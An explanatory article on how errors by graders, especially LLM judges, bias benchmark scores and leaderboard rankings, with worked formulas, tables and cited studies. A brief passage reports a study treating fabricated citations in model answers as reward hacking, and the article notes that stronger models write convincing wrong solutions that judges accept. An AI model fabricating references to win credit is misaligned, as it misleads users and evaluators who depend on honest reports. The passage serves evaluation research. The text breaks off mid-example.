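# How inaccurate graders misrepresent what an AI model can do

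## How model answers are turned into scores and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare them. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), systems that write text in reply to a prompt. A grader marks the replies, the marks are combined into a score, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. Developers quote these results when they release a model, and businesses and governments look at them when they choose one. Graders sometimes mark replies incorrectly, which can make the scores and rankings wrong.

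A model might be given an exam question whose answer is 35, work through it and end with "the answer is 35". A grader, meaning whatever assigns the mark, compares that ending with the stored answer and marks it correct, which counts as 1, or wrong, which counts as 0. If the average over 500 such questions is 0.72, the model's accuracy is 72%, and a second model that gets 74% on the same questions ranks higher. Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so evaluators often ask each question several times. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial.

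### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer key. It suits tasks with one short right answer, such as multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, because checking for a match takes no judgement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used no other method.

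Many tasks have a checkable result but no single right wording. For example, two programmers can fix the same bug with different code. The grader for such tasks is a program, often a set of unit tests, which are small scripts that run the code and check its output. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives the model a real bug report from a Python project. As Anthropic describes it, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The same approach applies to agents, which are models that act through software tools. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

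Neither method can mark an essay, a piece of advice or an explanation of a statute. For these, evaluators use a judge, a language model that reads the answer and grades it, usually against written criteria called a rubric. Judges did some of the scoring in 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, though that share is probably out of date because their sample stops in 2024. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, treats judges as a normal option wherever a program cannot verify the answer. It also tells evaluators to check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

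People also grade model answers, either as expert markers or as voters. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) write in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that expert markers remain the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. In tests at the research organisation RAND, the best AI judge did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans, at less than a thousandth of the cost. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. When the aim is to measure what people like, these votes are the direct evidence, and an AI judge is a substitute for them.

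Real benchmarks mix these methods. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of 664 exam questions, gives its judge the correct answer and has it decide only whether the model's answer is equivalent, because a plain string match would reject "the answer is 35" when the key is "35". Fixed rules could extract a final number from 70,431 of the answers, and the judge and the rules agreed on 99.31% of those. Agreement is very high because the judge only has to recognise a number. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency to accept or reject, but the disagreements are lopsided. The judge accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected and rejected 132 that the rules accepted, which would lift a score by about 0.3 percentage points relative to the rules. The rules failed to extract an answer from about a quarter of the runs. Those were presumably the messier ones, and this check does not show how well the judge graded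 them.

### Marking one answer or comparing two

A grader can mark answers one at a time, which gives an accuracy or, on a rubric scored from 1 to 5, an average grade. The grader can also compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The AlpacaEval benchmark, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues revised in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), compares every model with one fixed baseline and reports the win rate.

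An accuracy of 72% can be interpreted by looking at the questions, but interpreting a win rate also requires knowing the opponent. The same model might win 90% of its comparisons against a weak rival and 30% against a strong one. Comparison helps when quality has no natural unit, since a grader may see that one travel article is better than another without being able to say whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. However, comparing every pair takes much more grading as models are added, because ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Dev and colleagues also point out that sometimes there is no second answer to compare with.

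### MT-Bench and the turn to judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) began by observing that users strongly preferred models with extra training for conversation, yet standard benchmarks barely distinguished these models from the base models they were built on. Vicuna-13B, for example, is LLaMA-13B with further training on good conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Vicuna scored 52.1 and LLaMA 47.0. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 6.39 out of 10 and LLaMA 2.61.

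Those open-ended questions came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part prompts in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and maths. One prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. No answer key could list all the acceptable replies, and writing a program to mark them would be extremely hard. Zheng and colleagues therefore had LLMs judge the answers, either by picking the better of two or by scoring a single one. With either method, they could also show the judge a reference solution. They were not the first to use LLMs this way, and they credit an earlier blog post of their own and several papers from around the same time. They added a systematic comparison of the LLMs' judgments with people's.

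For that check, 58 human markers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with a human marker 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the founding evidence for LLM judges, and it is weaker than it looks. With ties counted, the two figures drop to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement was also near 100% for badly mismatched models but only about 70% for close ones, which are the ones people most need a leaderboard to rank.

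### True score and judged score

The true score is the score a model would get if a flawless grader marked every answer by a stated standard. The judged score is the one that the actual verdicts add up to. They can lie far apart even when the grader looks reliable. *Beyond Case Law* provides a real case. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes, and two of its authors marked GPT-4o's answers by hand, with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. They then compared their verdicts with a judge's:

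| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The agreement rate, the share of answers on which judge and humans gave the same verdict, is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. Even with agreement this high, the share of questions GPT-4o got right was almost ten points lower by the judge's marks (62.1%) than by the human marks (72.0%).

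Two other measures show how this happens. Sensitivity is the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer, here 61.2 out of 72.0, or 85%. Specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong answer, here 27.1 out of 28.0, or about 97%. So the judge rarely accepted a wrong answer but quite often rejected a correct one, typically one that was accurate but short on detail. The agreement rate counts both kinds of mistake together, so it doesn't show which was more common. If the same 11.7% disagreement had been split evenly between the two kinds, the judged score would have been exactly right.

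All of this takes the human verdict as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they assume that human markers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. How safe that is depends on the standard. When the standard is a fact, markers have little to argue about. If the correct answer is 35, an answer key that lists 53 is wrong whatever anyone thinks.

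Rating tasks such as judging whether a text is toxic or helpful often have several defensible ratings, depending on how the rater reads the instructions, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) illustrates. Pooling the raters' labels into one does not remove the problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined automated judges of code summaries and found that, where human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes it appear to match or surpass the raters.

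When a score measures a crowd's preference, a single vote cannot be wrong in the way an arithmetic answer can. The true score is the share of a stated population that would prefer the model's answer, and it may differ between populations. People also treat votes as evidence of something else, such as which model is more accurate. Votes used this way can be wrong, because a voter may prefer a false answer.

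Even a perfectly graded score is only evidence of what a model can do. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure, and only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of it. One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Test questions may also have leaked into a model's training data, which would raise its score above its real ability. This is one reason Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to researchers reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A score can also fall below a model's real ability if the prompt is poorly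 worded, since the model may fail a task that it could manage under another wording.

### Noise and bias

A benchmark contains some of the questions its authors might have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. For marks of 0 or 1, the typical size of the resulting error, called the standard error, is

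√( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n the number of questions. At a score of 62.1%, a hundred questions give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and ten thousand give 0.5. This is noise, and it shrinks as questions are added. Noise from a model that answers differently on each run averages out in the same way.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their marks question by question before computing the error. Both models tend to score lower on hard questions, so the subtraction cancels part of the noise. By his formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5.

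Grader bias is the expected judged score minus the true score, and adding questions does not change it. In the statute example, the bias was about −10 points. If the same judge marked ten thousand answers of the same kind, the usual 95% interval would run from roughly 61% to 63%, but the true score would still be 72%. The extra questions would only make evaluators more confident in a wrong score. Lee and colleagues make this objection to methods like Miller's, which assume that the grader's labels are true. Error bars on leaderboards normally cover only noise, and most benchmarks lack even these. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

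*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider population are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

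### From results to ranks

If every model has an accuracy on the same questions, ranking them means sorting a list. Head-to-head votes take more work, because some models will have met stronger opponents than others. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, β, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference in strengths:

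P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100% and large negative numbers to nearly 0%. The estimated strengths are the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the site finds these values with a logistic regression on its votes, and that it used to call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating.

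Leaderboards usually stretch the strengths onto the chess scale, where a gap of d points gives a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 points means the stronger model wins about 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 points means it wins 91%. A gap of 10 points means it wins 51.4%, and it would take around 4,600 direct votes between the two models to distinguish that from no gap. The rating method also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time. The method assumes that one number is enough to describe each competitor, and anything that sways the voters affects that number.

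Researchers often check a ranking that is cheaper to produce, such as one from a judge, against a ranking from human votes. They usually compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores the size of the scores, so a judge that took ten points off every model would still get a 1. Ordinary correlation between marks has a similar limitation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that a high correlation with human marks did not guarantee that a judge agreed with people the way people agree with each other. Rank correlation also barely reflects disagreement about which model is best. If two rankings of thirty models differ only in the order of the top two, their rank correlation is 0.9996.

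## How grading errors shift one model's score

In the statute example, a judge that accepted 85% of correct answers and rejected 97% of wrong ones turned a true score of 72.0% into a judged score of 62.1%. If those two rates hold for every question, they determine the judged score for any other true score.

### The formula

Write θ for the true score, as a fraction. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

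| | Correct answers (share θ) | Wrong answers (share 1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | θ × sensitivity | (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) |
| Grader rejects | θ × (1 − sensitivity) | (1 − θ) × specificity |

The expected judged score is the sum of the top row:

expected judged score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

expected judged score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

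For the statute judge, the top row is 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.032 = 0.621, which matches the measured score. Epidemiologists have long used the same equation to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and solving it for θ is the usual way to correct a score. The equation applies to any grader that gives one of two marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that it also applies to win rates if θ stands for the share of comparisons that people would award to the model.

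The formula describes a straight line whose slope is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A grader that accepts every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, and it gives every model a score of 100%.

### What happens to weak and strong models

Lee and colleagues work through a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its expected judged score is 0.6θ + 0.3:

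| True score | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected judged score | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones gives a score of 60 to a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, because it accepts 45 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. It gives a score of 84 to a model that gets 90 right, accepting 81 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. The same error rates raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger model's because the weaker model has more wrong answers that can be accepted and fewer correct ones that can be rejected.

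The score comes out right only where the two kinds of mistake cancel, at

θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

which here is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Models below that point get too high a score and models above it get too low a one. It therefore makes little sense to call a grader lenient or strict without saying whose answers it is marking. The statute judge has its crossover at about 18%, so it would mark down almost any model that people care about.

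This grader also shrinks a true gap of 10 points between two scores to 6, because subtracting one judged score from the other removes the constant and leaves J times the true gap. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a linear filter for this reason. The noise does not shrink, so an evaluator needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many questions to detect the gap.

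If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, true scores from 0% to 100% become expected measured scores between 30% and 90%. The floor is 1 minus the specificity, and the ceiling is the sensitivity. A model might beat the ceiling by luck on a short test, but no model can be expected to. If the best models on a leaderboard all stall just below 90%, the scores alone can't show whether the models have reached the limit of their ability or the grader is marking a tenth of their correct answers wrong.

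Progress near a perfect score also looks slower than it is. Suppose a new version of a model raises its true accuracy from 90% to 95%, which halves its mistakes. Its judged score rises from 84% to 87%, so its apparent mistakes fall from 16% to 13%, a drop of less than a fifth.

### Rare events

Safety evaluations often count something rare, such as harmful answers. Here, sensitivity is the probability that the grader flags a harmful answer, and specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one.

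Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 90 of these. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless answers, which is 495. With 585 flags in total, the reported rate is about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are false alarms. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported rate of 5%. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would only fall to 5.4%.

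Raising the grader's specificity to 0.99 would lower the reported rate to 1.9%, whereas catching every harmful answer would raise it by a tenth of a point, moving it further from the true rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reach a similar conclusion about evaluators who rely on assumed error rates. When failures are rare, as they note is typical of modern LLMs, a wrong assumption about the false-alarm rate causes most of the error in the result.

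Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the rest, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge A would therefore report a violation rate of about 20%, and judge B about 12%. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49), so it preserves more of any difference between two models. That is a good reason to choose it for comparing models, but J is only the slope of the line, and judge A's estimate of the violation rate is much further from the true 8.3%.

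The agreement rate is a poor guide here. Judge B agreed with the labels 90% of the time and judge A 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 91.7% of the time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had the same problem with a judge that checked whether the references in model answers exist. The study's plan required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels. The judge's pipeline reached 96%, but a judge that called every citation real could have done as well. The study therefore included a second check on 150 citations, chosen so that fabricated ones were well represented. Of 60 citations flagged as fabricated, 48 were. One person, the study's author, supplied all the human labels.

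### Why more questions do not help

The number of questions affects the standard error but does not appear in the formula. With Lee and colleagues' grader and a true score of 50%, the expected judged score is 60%, and the usual 95% interval settles around it:

| Questions | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | a little under half |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | practically none |
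| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | practically none |

The short test does better only because its interval is so wide. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulating a 1,000-question test 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores between 0% and 100%. The interval around the raw judged score almost never contained the true score, except at a few of those 21 values.

The bias can outweigh the noise even on a short test. The two are equal when the number of questions is s(1 − s) divided by the square of the bias, where s is the expected judged score. If the judged score is 60%, a bias of 10 points equals the noise at 24 questions, and a bias of 1 point does so at 2,400. With more questions than this break-even number, an evaluator would usually learn more by checking the grader than by writing more questions.

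### Measured error rates of judges

Many papers report only how often a grader agrees with humans, but some give enough detail to work out both error rates. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three candidate judges on 45 model answers to legal research questions. Three attorneys also marked the answers, using the same rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, 341 in all. Measured against the attorneys' majority verdict, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 83%. The attorneys agreed with each other on only 83.4% of the criteria, so the majority may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as GPT-5.4's errors.

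Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge, partly because it passed 66.3% of the criteria, close to the attorneys' 67.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 61.0%, although its J was slightly higher. The choice is sensible, but the match is close partly because GPT-5.4's crossover, about 63%, happens to be near this sample's true pass rate. By the formula, GPT-5.4 would give about 82% to a model that truly met 90% of the criteria.

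*CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in source code. It compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts as a judge with the majority verdict of human annotators on six samples of 100 items. The judge's sensitivity ranged from 82% to 97% and its specificity from 81% to 97%. These are good results, though the samples are small. One specificity, 86%, was calculated from 22 items, so its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 67% to 95%.

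Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found much worse judges. They had LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and human experts spent about 200 hours marking feedback from additional models. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Fourteen LLMs then judged it, and most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, but it would understate the differences between models. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's valid, while this judge would give them 93.2% and 95.0%.

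Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test, with its answer key as the reference. Fiedler gave the judges a model's reasoning with the final letter removed and asked them to decide whether the reasoning was sound enough to reach the correct answer. This setup probably makes the judges look somewhat less accurate than they are, because a model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning, and a judge that follows its instructions will then reject an answer that the key counts as correct.

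| Task | Reference | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | A true 10-point gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research criteria (Drozdov and colleagues) | Attorney majority | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 83% | 7.2 |
| Same | Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 91% | 7.7 |
| Same | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 90% | 7.5 |
| Bug-finding programs (*CheckerBench*) | Annotator majority | Claude Opus 5 | 82–97% | 81–97% | 7.5 to 8.7 |
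| Feedback on student code (Jain and colleagues) | Human experts | Most of 14 LLMs | above 96% | below 25% | under 2.5 |
| Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 54% | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro maths (Fiedler) | Answer key | Gemma 4 31B | 88% | 76% | 6.4 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | Answer key | Gemma 4 31B | 48% | 89% | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro law | Answer key | Mistral Large | 86% | 28% | 1.4 |

The MMLU-Pro rows are for answers by one model, Gemma 3 12B. The judges with the best figures are mostly newer and stronger, which may partly explain their results, but their tasks were also easier in some respects. Grading with a rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain is easier than working from a student's program and a paragraph of advice about it. The pair of rates in any one row of this table therefore can't be assumed to hold on a new benchmark.

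### When errors cluster

A single sensitivity and specificity fully describe a grader only if its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. In Fiedler's data, that chance also depended heavily on the subject. As a judge, Gemma 4 31B rejected more than half of the correct engineering answers, but in law it accepted 77% of the correct answers and 38% of the wrong ones. Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 12B a score of 72.3% in law, 39 points above the true score of 33.4%, and 69.9% in biology, 7 points below the true score of 76.6%. Its average error across subjects would therefore depend on how many law questions the benchmark included.

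Graders' errors also depend on how hard the problem is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions without seeing the correct ones. Sensitivity rose steadily as the problems got easier, while specificity showed no clear trend. This is apparently because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When they get a hard problem wrong, they may reject a correct answer because it differs from theirs. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. *SLMJury* (2026), which studied small models as judges, found that even its best judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition maths problems when these used unusual notation or an unfamiliar derivation.

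When errors cluster like this, the formula still holds within each group of questions, and the overall judged score is the average of the groups' judged scores, weighted by the number of questions in each. But the overall sensitivity depends on which questions the model gets right. Shen and colleagues write that a single pair of rates "conflates regimes of varying difficulty".

Imagine a benchmark that is half easy and half hard. The grader's specificity is 0.8 throughout, but its sensitivity is 0.98 on easy questions and 0.70 on hard ones. A model starts with 50% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, a true score of 35%. Its developers could then improve it in either of two ways:

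| | Easy | Hard | True score | Expected judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 35% | 44.5% |
| Better on easy questions | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60.1% |
| Better on hard questions | 50% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% |

Both improvements are worth 20 points, but the judged score rises by 15.6 points for one and 10 for the other. Strong models usually get the easy questions right already, so most of their remaining gains come on the hard ones, where a grader like this is least likely to give credit for a correct answer.

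A grader's error rates can also change as the model improves. In Zhou and colleagues' maths tests, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while stronger ones can make an early mistake and still write a consistent, convincing solution. So a developer who measured a judge's error rates on one model can't assume they hold for its successor.

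A score is sometimes more accurate when the grader's mistakes cluster in a few answers. *Legal Research Bench* counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so wrongly rejecting one criterion fails the whole answer. If a judge recognized 90% of the criteria that answers met, and its mistakes were independent, an answer that met all eight of its criteria would pass only 43% of the time. Yet as a judge, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority almost as often on whole answers (86.7%) as on single criteria (87.4%). Its mistakes were probably concentrated in a few answers, where several wrong verdicts do no more harm than one.

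## How grading errors change the order of models

When Zhou and colleagues had one judge grade a weak model and a strong one, the judge missed far more of the strong model's mistakes than the weak model's. Such differences can put models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, even if the grader is fairly accurate overall. A grader that makes many errors can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model.

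### Equal and unequal error rates

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the expected gap between their judged scores is Youden's J times the true gap. As long as J is positive, the better model has the higher expected score. Even a grader with a J of 0.1 would rank a hundred models correctly, given enough questions. A grader with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, so it reverses the order.

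When grading errors narrow the gap between two models' scores, noise can reverse their order more easily, a problem that a longer test fixes. Suppose two models have true scores of 80% and 76% on a test of 1,000 questions, and their marks are independent. With a perfect grader, the weaker model would score higher about 1.5% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the expected gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and the weaker model would score higher about 10% of the time.

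It does not fix the problem that arises when the rates differ. Let the grader have a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.90 on model A's answers, and 0.95 and 0.80 on model B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 76% |
| Correct answers accepted | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Expected judged score | 72.4% | 77.0% |
| Grader bias | −7.6 points | +1.0 point |

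Model A, the better model, now trails by 4.6 points. On a 100-question test, noise would still put A ahead about 23% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that falls to about 1%, so the longer test makes the wrong order nearly certain.

The usual measures of a grader's quality don't reveal this reversal. The grader agrees with the true marks on 88.4% of A's answers and 91.4% of B's, and its J is 0.78 for A and 0.75 for B. Most evaluators would be happy with any of these figures. But the order depends on the difference in grader bias between the two models, and B overtakes A because that difference is 8.6 points, more than A's true lead of 4 points.

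Unequal errors can also exaggerate a true lead, as they would in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where the judge was more lenient towards the stronger model's mistakes. The same leniency could put two strong models in the wrong order if only one of them writes up its mistakes convincingly. Most of the correct answers that the judge of statute questions rejected were short on detail, so that judge would probably lower a terse model's score more than a wordy one's.

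### When the judge is weaker than the models it marks

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge can rank a set of models in the exact reverse of their true order while being right most of the time. The result applies when each question has two possible answers, the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, and every model is right wherever the judge is right.

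An example with ten yes/no questions shows how grading errors can change the order of models. The judge is right on questions 1 to 8 and wrong on 9 and 10. One model is right on every question except 10, and another is right on all ten.

| | Questions 1–8 | Question 9 | Question 10 | True score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | right | wrong | wrong | 8 | 10 |
| Better model | right | right | wrong | 9 | 9 |
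| Perfect model | right | right | right | 10 | 8 |

The better model loses a point on question 9, where it is right and the judge is wrong. It gets a point on question 10 because there are only two options, so its wrong answer matches the judge's. The perfect model loses both points. Among models that get every other question right, each correct answer on these two lowers the judged score by one.

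On a yes/no test, when a model newly gets a question right, its judged score rises by a point if the judge also has the right answer and falls by a point if the judge has the wrong one. An improvement therefore raises the judged score only if the judge has the right answer to more than half of the newly solved questions. This is usually true for a model far below the judge's level, but it can't be true for a model that already gets right every question the judge does.

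The reversal depends on the models' mistakes overlapping with the judge's. If a judge with 80% accuracy made its mistakes independently of the models', a model with a true score of 90% would have an expected judged score of 74% and a perfect model would have one of 80%, so they would be ranked correctly. Real models fall between this case and the one that produces the reversal. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work that found that a better classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is mostly right wherever a worse one is.

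Dorner and colleagues also tested the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In one trial, they used the answers of GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, as the answer key. The models they marked with it included Claude Sonnet and hypothetical better versions of it, which they created by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5% or 10%. In a more realistic trial, they used answers from Llama-3-70B, which had 79% accuracy, to mark the ten models that led the MMLU ranking on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard in July 2024. Both keys changed the order heavily, though Llama's did not fully reverse it. Llama-3-70B was one of the ten models, so it was bound to get 100% when marked against its own answers.

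Newer models have long since overtaken all the real models in these rankings, but the same situation recurs whenever a new model beats all existing ones, because there is no stronger model to judge it. Human marks can correct the judge's verdicts, though Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at best halve the number of human marks needed.

A judge that is given the correct answer, like the one in *KCSAT-ML*, avoids most of this problem because it can recognise a correct answer even from a model much better at maths than itself. The risk is greatest when a judge has to work out the answer on its own.

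### What an agreement rate guarantees

In the ten-question example, the judge agrees with the true marks on 80% of each model's answers, yet the resulting order of the three models is completely wrong. For the copy of the judge, the disagreements are all wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the grader bias is +20 points. For the perfect model, they are all correct answers that the judge rejected, so the bias is −20 points. For the model in between, they are half of each, so the bias is 0.

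Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader's agreement rate on each model is r, its bias on a model can lie anywhere from −(1 − r) to +(1 − r). The biases on two models can therefore differ by up to 2(1 − r), so the grader is certain to rank the models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than that.

| Agreement rate for every model | Smallest true gap that guarantees the right order |
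|---|---|
| 80% | more than 40 points |
| 85% | more than 30 points |
| 90% | more than 20 points |
| 95% | more than 10 points |
| 99% | more than 2 points |

The 85% row matches GPT-4's rate of agreement with human markers on MT-Bench when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties. Suppose model A has a true score of 80% and the grader's only mistakes on it are rejections of correct answers. Its judged score is 65%. Model B has a true score of 51%, and the grader's only mistakes on it are acceptances of wrong answers, so its judged score is 66%. Model A is judged one point behind model B, although its true score is 29 points higher. Because leading models often differ by only a few points, Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, guaranteeing the correct order would require an agreement rate above 99% for each model.

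This is a worst case that actual graders seldom come near. It occurs only if every error on one model raises its score and every error on the other lowers that model's score. If a grader errs in the same direction on both, their biases can differ by at most 1 − r, or 15 points at 85% agreement. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models and J is positive, the expected order is correct at any agreement rate. In the earlier example of models A and B, the biases differed by 8.6 points, although the agreement rates allowed a difference of up to 20.

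Still, one-sided errors are fairly common. The statute judge disagreed with the human markers on 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers, and its bias was −9.9 points, close to the −11.7 it would have been if every error were a wrongful rejection. The ranking would be distorted most if the judge made the opposite kind of error on a second model. Evaluators can't tell whether this happened from one agreement rate pooled over all models, so they would need to count wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately for each model.

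### Mistakes that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions on HELM. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and checked how often the two wrong answers matched. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match one time in three. The average match rate was about 60%, and 97.5% of the pairs were above one in three.

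Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, with 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, and the obvious cause is that one is a version of the other that also reads images. But text-unicorn from Google and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

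Random choice is a weak baseline here, because some wrong options on an exam are more tempting than others, and two models with nothing in common might both pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement on errors, since two models that were both right would count as sharing an error. This might partly explain why more accurate models have been found to agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies, because faulty questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. Neither explanation makes the models safe to use as judges of one another, since a judge that is drawn to the same wrong answer will still accept it.

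The effect on scores follows from simple counting. When a judge's answers serve as the key, a model gets a mark for every question that both get right and for every question on which both give the same wrong answer. It loses the mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. So

grader bias = share of questions with a shared wrong answer − share that only the model gets right

A hypothetical judge with 80% accuracy grades three models: one weaker than the judge, one related to it and equally accurate, and one stronger. On questions that both the judge and the model get wrong, the weaker and stronger models each give the same wrong answer as the judge 60% of the time, and the related model does so 90% of the time.

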